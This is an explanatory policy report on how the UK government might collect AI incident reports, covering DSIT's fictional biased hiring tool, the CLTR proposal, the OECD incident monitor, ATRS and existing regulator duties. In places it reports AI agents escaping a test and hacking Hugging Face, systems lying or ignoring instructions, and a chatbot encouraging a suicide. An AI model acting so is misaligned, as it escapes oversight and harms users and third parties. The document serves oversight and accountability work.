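# Proposals for a United Kingdom government AI incident reporting regime

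## AI incidents and the UK bodies that might hear of them

The United Kingdom has no general duty to tell the government when an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm or nearly does. Regulators in some industries require reports of particular kinds of failure, and some AI companies voluntarily share information with officials. Otherwise, officials tend to learn of an AI failure from a complaint, a lawsuit or the news. Since 2024 a think tank, parliamentary select committees and ministers have proposed ways to collect reports of these incidents from the companies that build AI models, the organisations that use them and the public. The proposals differ over which events count, who should report them, which body should hold the reports and whether Parliament has to legislate first.

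In February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the lead department on AI, described a fictional case in which an accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a recruitment tool from a British company, Quantum Talent Technologies. Quantum built the tool on a powerful AI model from a company outside the UK. The tool shortlists candidates from their application forms, and it rejects a Ms Smith, who is clearly suitable for the job. She asks why, gets an unsatisfactory answer from the recruiting manager and files a discrimination claim. Only then does an investigation find that the tool discriminates, because the underlying model learned from biased employment records.

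DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) uses the story to show how legal liability tends to fall on the last company in the chain. The story also raises the question of who in government would learn that the tool was faulty, and how. In DSIT's account, neither company informs any public body. A tribunal would learn of the fault because Ms Smith was persistent enough to sue. If she had applied elsewhere instead, quite possibly nobody would have noticed the fault, and any other employer with the same tool would have kept using it.

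Ms Smith's case is an AI incident, meaning an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or misuse caused harm. If the recruiting manager had spotted the odd result and put her back on the shortlist, it would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The foreign company is the developer, since it built the model. The accountancy firm is the deployer, the organisation that put the system to use. DSIT's glossary is loose enough that Quantum Talent Technologies counts as both, a developer because it adapted a model and a deployer because it supplied an application.

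An incident reporting regime consists of the rules and institutions that determine who reports which events, to whom, how fast, and what happens to the reports. The details matter even in this small case. The developer knows its model best but cannot see an accountancy firm's shortlists. The firm has the shortlists but may not realise that anything is wrong. Ms Smith knows she lost out but may not know that software made the decision. When DSIT consulted on its AI policy in 2023, over half of those who answered a question on redress thought the existing routes inadequate. Respondents said that people cannot identify the harm AI does them if they cannot tell when and how an organisation uses it.

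### Why safety-critical industries collect reports

In civil aviation, anyone involved who knows of an aircraft accident or a "serious incident" in the UK must notify the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), part of the Department for Transport, without delay, so reporting does not depend on complaints from victims. A serious incident is one that very nearly became an accident, such as two aircraft narrowly avoiding a collision. AAIB inspectors work out what happened, publish a report and send safety recommendations to the manufacturers, airlines, regulators or others who can act on them. Their job is to prevent future accidents rather than apportion blame, so crews and engineers have less reason to withhold information.

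Crashes are rare, so an airline that learned only from its own would learn slowly, and only after people had been hurt or killed. Near misses are more common and often have the same causes. Many airlines also fly the same type of aircraft, so a fault that one of them finds is probably present in the others' fleets.

That last point applies fairly directly to AI. DSIT observed that a single flaw in one general-purpose model might cause several harms across the whole economy, and gave the example of a biased model used in both healthcare and recruitment systems. Hospitals and accountancy firms don't usually share information with each other, so someone else would have to compare their reports. The comparison with aviation is weaker on detection, because a discriminatory shortlist looks much like any other and is harder to notice than a plane crash.

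### The bodies a report might reach

The UK has no single AI regulator. Responsibility lies mostly with regulators that predate the current generation of AI, each with its own field. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, the Financial Conduct Authority covers financial services, Ofcom covers communications, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency covers medical devices, including software. Several already receive compulsory reports of failures in their fields, whether or not AI played a part. The ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission would be the most likely to take an interest in a case like Ms Smith's if someone reported it to them.

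These regulators can regulate deployers more easily than developers. DSIT conceded in 2024 that many of them can struggle to enforce existing rules on the companies that design and train the most powerful general-purpose models, and that such models do not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit. A fault in such a model could therefore appear in four or five sectors without clearly being any regulator's responsibility.

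The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is the government's technical authority on cyber security. It gives guidance and helps organisations under attack. In November 2023 it published guidelines for building AI systems securely. Its remit would naturally cover the theft of an AI model or a break-in by an AI system, but not a biased recruitment tool.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025, is a government research body that concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its website describes its work as research into what advanced AI can do, the development and testing of ways to reduce the risks, and cooperation with developers and other governments. In a 2024 document, DSIT gave it the additional task of setting up channels for exchanging information with companies,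 academics, other governments and the public, "on a voluntary basis". The same document states that AISI "is not a regulator". If its tests reveal a dangerous capability, it can raise the matter with the developer and the rest of government, but it cannot order a fix. Leading companies have pledged to give it priority access to their models, but they are not legally obliged to do so.

AISI has staff who could understand a technical report. In an October speech, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said it had over a hundred technical experts (Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). AISI is perhaps the body best able to understand an incident at a frontier developer, but it can receive only what the developer chooses to send.

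In July 2026, several AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little human supervision) escaped the limits of a test at the American developer OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether Narayan thought them adequate, and whether frontier companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. She did not identify any British victims.

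### Where AI policy sits since July 2026

The government had decided to abolish DSIT, so Onwurah addressed the letter to a minister with posts in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

Rishi Sunak's government created DSIT in 2023, according to BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, and Labour enlarged it the following year by moving the Government Digital Service there. On 21 July 2026 the Leader of the House of Lords, Baroness Smith of Basildon, set out a reorganisation of departments in a written statement on behalf of the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, according to Markson (2026), in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*. The news service MLex ran the headline *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The Cabinet Office published the official list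 of each department's new responsibilities a day later in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

| Area of work | Home after the July 2026 changes |
|---|---|
| AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector, AISI | Cabinet Office |
| Online safety, misinformation and disinformation, telecoms, the Government Digital Service | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| Science and innovation | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |

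The government announced DSIT's abolition on 21 July, but individual teams may have moved later, since the Cabinet Office wrote that the department's functions "will be redistributed". Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* already treated the department as gone, and added that nobody yet knew which department would sponsor the ICO.

The UK government's press release of 24 July, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, gives AISI a slightly more specific location than the table does. It assigns responsibility for the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that combines Number 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office. The unit also contains a new AI Taskforce, which directs the government's AI strategy. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs the taskforce, while Narayan leads it and attends Cabinet.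 In September the government linked the institute and the taskforce more closely by giving Jade Leung a post in each. Leung is the institute's vice-chair and advises the taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). When AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, posted their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on AISI's website on 30 November, the foot of the page still placed the institute in DSIT.

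AISI has moved closer to the Prime Minister, but the announcements gave it no new legal powers. The changes also divided responsibility for AI-related harms among more ministers than before. The culture department might now handle a chatbot that harms a child, as an online safety matter, while the Cabinet Office handles a frontier model that misbehaves in testing. The Cabinet Office did not mention incident reports in its list of transferred responsibilities.

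### What government policy said about incidents in 2023 and 2024

The arrangement of many regulators and no central one was a deliberate choice. In March 2023 the government published a white paper (a formal statement of policy plans) on AI regulation. It set out five principles for existing regulators to apply within their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
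- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

Ministers later told Parliament, in a February 2024 statement, that they had chosen this course "instead of designing a complex new regulatory system from scratch" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2024). The white paper also proposed a "central function" inside government to keep the regulators consistent with one another. DSIT described it as a way to coordinate, oversee and evaluate the whole framework.

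When DSIT summarised the white paper a year later, it listed the principles and the central function but no duty on companies to report incidents. The principle closest to incident reporting, contestability and redress, would help Ms Smith challenge her rejection, but would not on its own alert anyone who could warn other employers about the faulty tool.

The government came much closer to incident reporting in October 2023, when it published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* days before hosting an international AI Safety Summit. The document lists nine practices for the few companies developing frontier AI to consider. Under information sharing, the government asked them to report "any details of security or safety incidents or near-misses" to the relevant government authorities. This covered any compromise of the security of a company or its systems, and any incident in which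 an AI system, "deployed or not", causes substantial harm or comes close to doing so.

The definition is broad enough to cover near misses and models that a company is still testing in-house, so an escape from a test like the one at OpenAI would plausibly qualify. It is narrower on harm, which must be substantial, and narrower still on who reports. Neither Count Your Pennies Ltd nor its supplier is a frontier developer, so nothing in the document would have prompted either to report.

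The government also said a report could describe the event, its location and dates, the people affected and the harm they suffered, the models involved, who was managing the response, and how the company might have avoided the incident. It said companies should report events that point to more severe risks as soon as possible, but set no deadline in hours or days. Companies could publish a version of the report without the sensitive details, and share some details with competitors so that others could learn from them. Vulnerability reporting is a separate practice in which outsiders tell a company about weaknesses they find in its system. These reports can arrive before anything has gone wrong and go to the developer first, so they do not replace reporting incidents to the government.

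The UK government defined a "relevant government authority" as a national or intergovernmental body "with the appropriate mandate to receive information" from frontier companies, but did not name a single recipient for incident reports. It suggested sending full information to central authorities with a focus on AI, a category that included central government bodies, security agencies and regulators, and sending some security matters directly to the security agencies. Companies would have had to work out for themselves whom to contact about an incident. The government also did not require them to report, writing that it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". DSIT later noted that seven frontier companies had published safety policies before the summit at ministers' request, but publishing a safety policy does not necessarily commit a company to reporting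 incidents.

The February 2024 document that contains Ms Smith's story was the government's response to the consultation on the white paper. DSIT reported in it that the central function had started work. A new team would monitor AI risks across the economy and build a register of them, to give regulators and departments "a single source of truth on AI risks". DSIT listed eight strands of work for the function, including risk assessment, coordination between regulators, a review of gaps in regulators' powers, and monitoring of how well the framework performed. The list did not include collecting incident reports. Without such reports, the team would have to fill the register from research, expert opinion and whatever regulators passed on.

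When DSIT consulted on AI regulation, some participants at round tables with regulators said that meaningful transparency might require the government to make developers and deployers disclose information at set points. A few written responses raised the monitoring of AI models after release. Later in 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that studies extreme risks, made a proposal on incident reporting.

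### What a statutory mandate is

A statutory mandate is a power or duty that a body holds under an Act of Parliament, or under regulations that ministers make using an Act. Without one, ministers can still set up an office, hire analysts, publish a form and invite companies to fill it in. But companies can legally ignore the invitation, and those that accept must rely on the office's assurances about who will see their confidential information. Parliament can instead make reporting compulsory, set penalties for failing to report, and specify what the recipient may do with the reports.

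The principles in the white paper had no statutory force, and most respondents to DSIT's consultation favoured a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to them. DSIT expected to introduce such a duty eventually, but held off in 2024 because it thought a non-statutory approach offered "critical adaptability". The duty would have required regulators to take account of the principles, but would not have required any company to report anything.

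DSIT said the government would consider legislating for binding rules on developers of the most capable models only if existing legal powers could not deal with the risk and it was not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. It would also need to be confident that compulsory measures would reduce the risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

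Legal powers have little effect without staff to use them. In the October 2026 speech, Narayan said that the laws Parliament had passed to protect children in the mills of the Industrial Revolution achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The factory inspectorate followed in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

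## The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's 2024 proposal

Shortly before the July 2024 general election, CLTR published *AI incident reporting*, a policy paper by Tommy Shaffer Shane, one of its policy managers. Shaffer Shane argued that AI has a history of failing in ways nobody anticipated. Aviation and medicine collect and investigate reports of such failures, but the UK's plans for regulating AI had no effective system for doing so. Shaffer Shane wanted the government to learn of new kinds of harm "not through the news, but through proven processes of incident reporting". CLTR hoped that the next government would act on the paper, according to Verdict's *New report calls for UK government to implement greater AI safety*.

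None of the paper's three recommendations needed an Act of Parliament or a new regulator. Shaffer Shane presented incident reports as something the existing approach already required. DSIT's central function was supposed to monitor AI risks across the economy, which is hard to do without information about failures.

### What DSIT would do with the reports

The most routine use of reports would be to monitor how AI was causing safety problems in practice, so that the government could adjust its rules and organisations could change how they used the technology. Ms Smith's rejected job application would be a minor entry on its own, but thirty similar entries about the same recruitment tool would give the Equality and Human Rights Commission good reason to examine it.

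Shaffer Shane also wanted reports to help the government coordinate its response to major incidents, where speed is critical, and then investigate the root causes and share the lessons with other sectors. In such an incident, the government would need to act on one early report rather than wait for thirty entries. It would also need someone on duty to read the report, and access to the company's logs and engineers. CLTR covered emergencies in a separate report in 2025.

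The remaining use is early warning. AISI and DSIT's central AI risk function would look for signs of larger future harms and use them in their risk assessments. The risk function had ten officials in February 2024, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If an AI agent deletes the wrong files on a test server, nobody is hurt, but those officials may learn something about how the same model would behave with access to a hospital's records.

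These uses require different kinds of reports. Monitoring can work with late and patchy reports if there are many of them and they describe events in a comparable way. An emergency response may require a report within hours. Early warning depends on near misses and technical detail, which usually stay inside the company that built or ran the system. A simple web form would probably be good enough for monitoring but do little for emergencies.

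### The failures DSIT would not hear about

Shaffer Shane lists the government's own use of AI in public services among the likely blind spots. An AI system might wrongly cut off someone's benefits, contribute to a miscarriage of justice or mark a student's exam incorrectly. The department running the tool is best placed to see a pattern in such errors, though the people affected may complain well before the department looks for one.

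Another blind spot concerns foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. Shaffer Shane was concerned about bias in these models and about misaligned agents, which are AI agents that pursue goals their developers or users did not intend. Misaligned agents were a fairly speculative worry for a government department in mid-2024, but two years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

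The paper also covers deliberate misuse, such as disinformation campaigns and the development of biological weapons. Shaffer Shane wrote of "detected use", and the company that provides the model will often be the one to detect it, because it can see users' requests. If someone misuses an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer may see nothing.

The last group covers harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists. People trust these products deeply and tell them a great deal about themselves, which Shaffer Shane thought could lead to abuse, manipulation, radicalisation or dangerous advice. The paper cites a 2023 case in which an AI system encouraged a Belgian man to end his own life. Public bodies would not ordinarily see such conversations because they are private, although a family may find them on a phone afterwards and the company may hold a copy.

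Ministers can instruct departments to report their own failures, but private companies, many of them abroad, hold most of the evidence on foundation models, misuse and AI companions. Shaffer Shane accepted that some regulators would collect some incident reports, but thought these were unlikely to capture the novel harms of frontier AI.

### Where the figure of 10,000 incidents comes from

As evidence that AI often goes wrong, Shaffer Shane wrote that news outlets had recorded over 10,000 safety incidents in deployed AI systems since 2014. The figure comes from a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Software produced the count from news stories, so what the figure means depends on how the software counted incidents.

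The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the method the monitor used until November 2024. Event Registry, a news-tracking service, processed more than 150,000 English-language articles a day. Its software identified the names in a sentence, such as a carmaker and its driver-assistance system, and a language model estimated the probability that the sentence described an AI incident involving them. A second model used that sentence and the next two to classify the event by severity, type of harm and the people affected.

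Event Registry defined AI broadly, as any machine doing a task that people think, or once thought, needs human intelligence. This included simple statistical credit scores and software that reads handwritten addresses on letters. An event could count because of actual harm, potential harm or a departure from expected performance, and the lowest severity level was for hazards, including hypothetical future harms. An unknown share of the 10,000 entries therefore describes events in which nobody was harmed, so "safety incidents in deployed AI systems" is too definite a description of the total.

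Event Registry tested the incident detector on 245 examples of real incidents and 94 lookalikes chosen for their resemblance to incidents. The detector found 90% of the real ones, and 89% of the examples it flagged were real, which implies that it also flagged about 27 of the 94 lookalikes (29%). Real incidents outnumbered lookalikes by more than two to one in the test, but they probably don't in a day's news. If lookalikes were three times as common as incidents, about half of the flagged sentences would be false alarms. The model that sorted events was less precise, at 76% for severity and 57% for the type of harm.

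The OECD has since replaced this method. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how newer language models sort clusters of news stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, then check the individual articles. An incident is now defined as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Hazards include near misses and dangers that have not yet come close to causing harm.

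The OECD is reclassifying older entries by the new method, so the total for the decade before Shaffer Shane's paper may change. The current rate is also uncertain, because the OECD's account gives around 10 incidents or hazards a day in one passage and an average of 30 in another. The lower rate would add about 3,650 entries a year and the higher nearly 11,000, more than the monitor had recorded in the whole decade to 2024. Such a rise could reflect more AI failures, more journalists writing about AI or better detection by the software, and the total alone is not enough to distinguish these causes.

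Counting news stories also inflates the number in some cases and lowers it in others. The software groups articles about the same event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A long court case could produce several entries. But the monitor created only one entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), from a story about more than 300 separate reports of AI systems escaping their users' control, lying or ignoring instructions.

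The monitor is more useful as a guide to what the press covers. In February 2026 the OECD published *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, which sorts the entries into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and health, and tracks which ones gain or lose coverage relative to the others. The count cannot give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times people used AI systems without trouble, and it misses any failure that no journalist hears about. The OECD has described the incidents in the media as only the tip of the iceberg, and it is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly.

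So 10,000 is a poor estimate of how often AI had caused harm by 2024. Shaffer Shane's criticism that the government relied on the news to find out about failures doesn't depend on that figure, and even the best available count was a count of news stories.

### Recording failures in the government's own AI

Shaffer Shane recommended that DSIT begin with the government's own AI, and called this "low-hanging fruit". Public bodies already had a form for describing their algorithms, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which the government introduced in November 2021. DSIT could expand it to include a framework for reporting incidents. The reports would go directly to a government body, which might also share them with the public.

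A body that uses an algorithmic tool currently fills in a two-part template, with a plain-language summary for the public and a more detailed account for experts, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. The record covers how the tool contributes to decisions, how humans oversee it, its technical specification and a risk assessment, as the minister Ian Murray told Parliament in an answer on Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). Suppliers have to give the body enough information to complete it. The Government Digital Service, which runs the standard, publishes the finished records on GOV.UK.

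The standard is compulsory for government departments, and for arm's-length bodies that provide public or frontline services or deal directly with the public. It applies to tools that significantly influence public decision-making or interact directly with people, according to a July 2025 answer, also on Parallel Parliament. Councils and other public bodies may use it voluntarily. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows bodies to withhold information that might endanger health and safety, prejudice law enforcement or someone's commercial interests, or help people game the system.

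An algorithmic transparency record describes what a tool is for and how it should work, but need not mention later failures. Visitors to *Algorithmic transparency records* on GOV.UK can filter by organisation, function, region, phase and several other fields, none of which concerns incidents. One of the phases is "Retired", but this label doesn't show whether a tool caused serious harm or reached the end of its contract.

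The 2020 exam grades in England show what an incident record could add. Students could not sit their exams because of the pandemic, so the regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set their grades. Schools sent in a predicted grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For most classes, the model calculated how many of each grade to give the school, largely from its results in earlier years, and awarded them in rank order. For small classes, it gave more weight to teachers' predictions, which tended to be higher. Small classes are more common in private schools. The OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI* describes the outcome as unfairly benefiting private school students and holding down results at publicly funded schools.

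Shaffer Shane's recommendation does not specify which fields an incident record should contain. The illustration below uses much the same details that the government asked frontier developers to consider reporting in 2023, and adds a field for other organisations at risk.

| Field | Possible entry for the 2020 A-level grades |
|---|---|
| Organisation and tool | Ofqual; statistical model for setting grades |
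| Dates | Results issued on 13 August 2020, withdrawn on 17 August |
| Event | Nearly 40% of A-level grades came out lower than teachers' predictions |
| People affected | A-level students in England, especially in larger classes at state schools |
| Harm | Unfairly low grades; lost university offers |
| Probable cause | Heavy reliance on schools' past results; different treatment of small classes |
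| Response | Students received their teachers' predicted grade if it was higher |
| Others at risk | Bodies that judge individuals by the past results of a group |

The last field would be most useful to the rest of government. A department planning to score benefit claims or visa applications could search for earlier tools that failed because they judged people by their group. Ofqual's model was a statistical formula, but ATRS covers algorithmic tools in general, so a public body could not omit a failure by arguing that the tool was not AI.

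Better information might not have prevented this failure. Scotland issued grades based on a similar process on 4 August, faced the same complaints and reversed its decision on 11 August. The reversal was widely reported, but ministers in England still released the model's grades two days later.

A log would probably be more useful for failures that are harder to notice. Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank* mentions a government algorithm that wrongly flagged about 200,000 people for possible benefit fraud. Each claimant would have known only about the inquiry into their own claim, but the department could see how many of its inquiries found no fraud. A duty to log such patterns could have exposed the problem sooner.

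### How far ATRS had come by late 2026

The government announced in February 2024 that ATRS would become compulsory for central departments, but departments published few records at first. That November Peter Kyle, then secretary of state at DSIT, admitted that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent" about algorithms, according to *How is AI being used in UK government* by the law firm Burges Salmon.

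Publication then sped up. By May 2025 there were 59 records, 53 of them published in the previous 12 months, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The OECD counted 125 in April 2026. By August an independent collection, Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, contained 136 records from 73 public bodies. The government also kept its promise to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every relevant tool it had identified in its departments as of March that year. The promise did not cover the departments' associated public bodies.

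It is not known what share of the government's tools those 136 records cover. When an MP asked in early 2026 whether DSIT kept a register of AI systems across government, Murray pointed to ATRS, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Parallel Parliament also reproduces Murray's answer to another MP, who asked how many AI tools were in use and how the government enforced the standard. Murray replied that no single compulsory mechanism counted every AI tool in government. An incident form attached to ATRS records would not capture failures in tools for which departments have never published a record.

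The government had therefore built up much of the register that Shaffer Shane wanted to extend, but had not added the incident reports. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service evaluated how well the records increased people's understanding of government algorithms and their trust in them, according to its *Working in the open*. The OECD article mentions that the government was considering outside experts' recommendations for a future update of the standard. An update would be an obvious opportunity to add a section on incidents without new legislation.

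### The survey of gaps and the pilot database

Shaffer Shane also asked DSIT to commission regulators and consult experts to confirm where the most worrying gaps in reporting lay. This would help decide which incidents mattered most and show who would have to take part and what incentives they would need. It was a reasonable step to propose before designing a national system. A medical device regulator may already receive reports about a faulty diagnostic tool, in which case a second form would only waste a hospital's time, while incidents involving an AI companion may not be reported to anyone.

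DSIT had already planned to review gaps in regulators' powers, but a regulator can have ample powers and still not receive incident reports. The government does not appear to have published the kind of survey of incident reporting that Shaffer Shane proposed. Such a survey would have at least partly answered a question Onwurah was still asking the AI minister in her September 2026 letter, published on the UK Parliament website, about what reporting requirements existed for events like the Hugging Face break-in.

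The paper's remaining recommendation was to build capacity within DSIT to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database. The DSIT team would start with the most urgent gap identified by regulators and experts, and could eventually collect all the AI incident reports that UK regulators receive. DSIT did not announce such a database before it was abolished.

AISI took on some related work, though it mostly learns about problems by testing models itself. In March 2026 an MP asked what mechanisms gave the institute systematic information about incidents involving AI in critical national infrastructure. Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, replied that AISI collaborated closely with leading developers, and that its tests had found many weaknesses that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before releasing their models, according to Parallel Parliament's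 *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Narayan did not mention any channel for incident reports. Tests before release are valuable, but they can't reveal incidents that happen once an organisation such as a water company is using the model.

The Loss of Control Observatory, which CLTR runs and AISI funds, is the nearest thing to a pilot database. Since November 2025 it has collected cases of AI systems acting against their users' wishes, which it finds in users' posts on the social network X, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). It logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June.

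The observatory has shown that a small outside team can gather incidents quickly, without legal powers or the help of AI companies. But it depends on people who notice a problem, use X and choose to post about it. It therefore probably picks up more incidents from software developers whose coding agents misbehave than from, for example, benefit claimants. Publicity about the Hugging Face break-in may have prompted more people to post, which could explain part of the doubling in July. The observatory also sees little of what happens inside AI companies, and it has called on them to monitor and disclose serious incidents themselves, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026).

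### Reactions in 2024

Experts gave the paper a mixed but broadly positive reception, according to the trade-press article *AI incident reporting shortcomings leave regulatory safety hole*. An investor quoted by Computing supported the idea. Shaffer Shane claimed wider backing from a broad consensus of experts, the US and Chinese governments and the EU. That support was for incident reporting in general, and its supporters could still disagree about who should have to file reports.

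Veera Siivonen of Saidot, a company that sells AI governance software, wanted a balance between regulation and room for the industry to experiment, according to The Digital Insider's *Think tank calls for AI incident reporting system*. CLTR's recommendations put almost no burden on start-ups, because they began with the government's own tools and left the scope of any wider system for later. Siivonen's concern applies more to compulsory reporting by private firms. A start-up could reasonably object to reporting every wrong answer from its chatbot, so much would depend on how serious an event had to be before a firm must report it.

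In *AI incident reporting shortcomings leave regulatory safety hole*, an employment lawyer raised the question of extending whistleblower protection to people who report to DSIT. UK law protects workers who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing, but they qualify more easily if they tell a body on an official list for that type of concern. An engineer who sent evidence of a concealed AI failure to a new DSIT team might therefore take a greater risk than one who went to a listed regulator. Whistleblower protection matters for any reporting system because a company that wants to hide an incident is unlikely to report it.

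### Whether private firms would have to report

None of CLTR's three recommendations would require private firms to report incidents. Shaffer Shane expected the survey of gaps to identify the "stakeholders and incentives required to establish a functional regime", which leaves the question of whether to make reporting mandatory until after the survey.

A proposal published in the United States a few months earlier was more definite that some reporting should be compulsory. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended a system that combined three kinds of reporting. Regulations would require organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Organisations could report other incidents voluntarily, and members of the public could submit their own reports. The system would still need rules on which incidents organisations had to report.

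Beginning with the public sector would be more practical because the government knows more about who should be reporting there. Aviation authorities have this information because they license airlines. ATRS gives the government a partial list of its own AI tools and the bodies responsible for them. The government has no similar list of the accountancy firms, schools and clinics that use AI, and many of them may not know which model is inside the software they bought. A duty on the few companies that build frontier models would be much easier to administer than one on every deployer, but it would probably miss cases like Ms Smith's.

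The recommendations also do not set a threshold of seriousness or a deadline for reporting, or specify whether near misses count. Companies might also want to know whether a report could be used against them in court, or reach their competitors through a freedom of information request. A voluntary system would have to reassure them on both points before many took part.

If a British family found a conversation like the Belgian man's on a relative's phone, an expanded ATRS would not cover it, because a private company ran the chatbot. The survey of gaps might identify AI companions as a priority, and the pilot database might then accept a report from the family, if they knew it existed. The company would hold the full conversation and might know of similar ones with other users, but CLTR's recommendations would not require it to tell the government.

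## What existing regulators are already told

The government could leave AI incident reporting to the regulators that already receive reports of failures in their own fields. Shaffer Shane doubted that this would capture the novel harms of frontier AI, and wanted DSIT to survey the gaps. Most of the reporting duties are public, so it is possible to estimate what such a survey would find.

Five sets of reporting duties seem the most likely to cover an AI failure. Only those on self-driving vehicles exist because of AI. The other four mainly cover other problems, such as lost laptops, faulty pacemakers, bank outages and falls from ladders.

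| Event | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data breach | The organisation responsible for the data | A breach of security affecting personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | ICO |
| Medical device incident | The manufacturer or its UK representative | A device may have contributed to actual or potential death or serious harm to health | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on severity | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) |
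| Operational incident in finance (from March 2027) | Regulated financial firms | A disruption or data problem that poses a serious risk to consumers, firms or markets | 24 hours after deciding that it qualifies; 4 hours after detection for payment firms | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) or Bank of England |
| Workplace injury | Employers, the self-employed and people in control of premises | Death, a listed serious injury, more than seven days off normal work, or a listed dangerous occurrence | 10 days, or 15 for injuries that qualify only through time off work | Health and Safety Executive (HSE) or another workplace safety regulator |
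| Occurrence in a self-driving pilot | The company running the pilot | Safety-relevant occurrences, such as collisions and traffic offences | First notice in 24 hours, report in 30 days | Department for Transport and its agencies |

Essential services, such as power and water companies, also have cyber reporting duties under the network and information systems (NIS) regime.

### Medical devices and the Yellow Card

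Software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. An AI tool for finding tumours on scans therefore falls under the same reporting rules as a pacemaker. The government tightened those rules in Great Britain on 16 June 2025, according to the MHRA's *Medical devices*. Under the MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements*, manufacturers now have 15 days to report most serious incidents, down from 30. They have 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious decline in someone's health, and two days for a serious threat to public health.

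A manufacturer must report an event that led, or might have led, to harm of this kind if it suspects that its device contributed. The harm can be indirect, and the MHRA's examples include misdiagnosis and delayed diagnosis. Manufacturers must also report near misses, such as a fault that a user spots before it affects a patient, if a repeat could kill or seriously harm someone. The MHRA tells manufacturers to report when in doubt and not to wait for complete information.

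Manufacturers also have to watch for patterns. They set thresholds based on the incidents they expect, and must tell the MHRA about a significant increase in number or severity that could alter the balance between a device's risks and benefits. This could be particularly useful for AI. Suppose a company sells a tool that finds 95 of every 100 tumours. The tool will miss the other five even when it works as described, so the company might not regard a single miss as an incident. If a hospital then buys a new scanner whose images the tool analyses poorly, the problem would appear as a rise in misses, provided someone is counting them.

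Anyone, including patients and clinicians, can report a problem through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme if they suspect that a medicine or medical device caused it. The scheme began in 1964, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, as a way for doctors to report suspected side effects of medicines.

When the MHRA passes a public report about a device to the manufacturer, the manufacturer must investigate and respond within the usual deadlines. If the manufacturer thinks the event is not a serious incident, it must give the root cause and explain why the event does not qualify, but the MHRA can overrule it. During an investigation, the manufacturer normally has three working days to provide any information the MHRA requests.

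A public reporting scheme for AI could copy much of this. Someone like Ms Smith, the rejected job applicant in DSIT's example, could report a suspicion without identifying the company at fault or proving that its software discriminated. But the Yellow Card is effective for devices partly because the manufacturer has a legal duty to respond. Without a similar duty, companies could ignore the complaints an AI scheme collected.

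It would also depend on people realising that AI was involved, and patients may not know that software read their scans. Even with medicines, most side effects go unreported.

The MHRA's guidance on what an incident report should contain doesn't mention any question about AI. But reports include a unique device identifier if the product has one, so the MHRA could find reports about AI devices by checking the identifiers against a list of devices that use AI.

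### Operational incidents in finance

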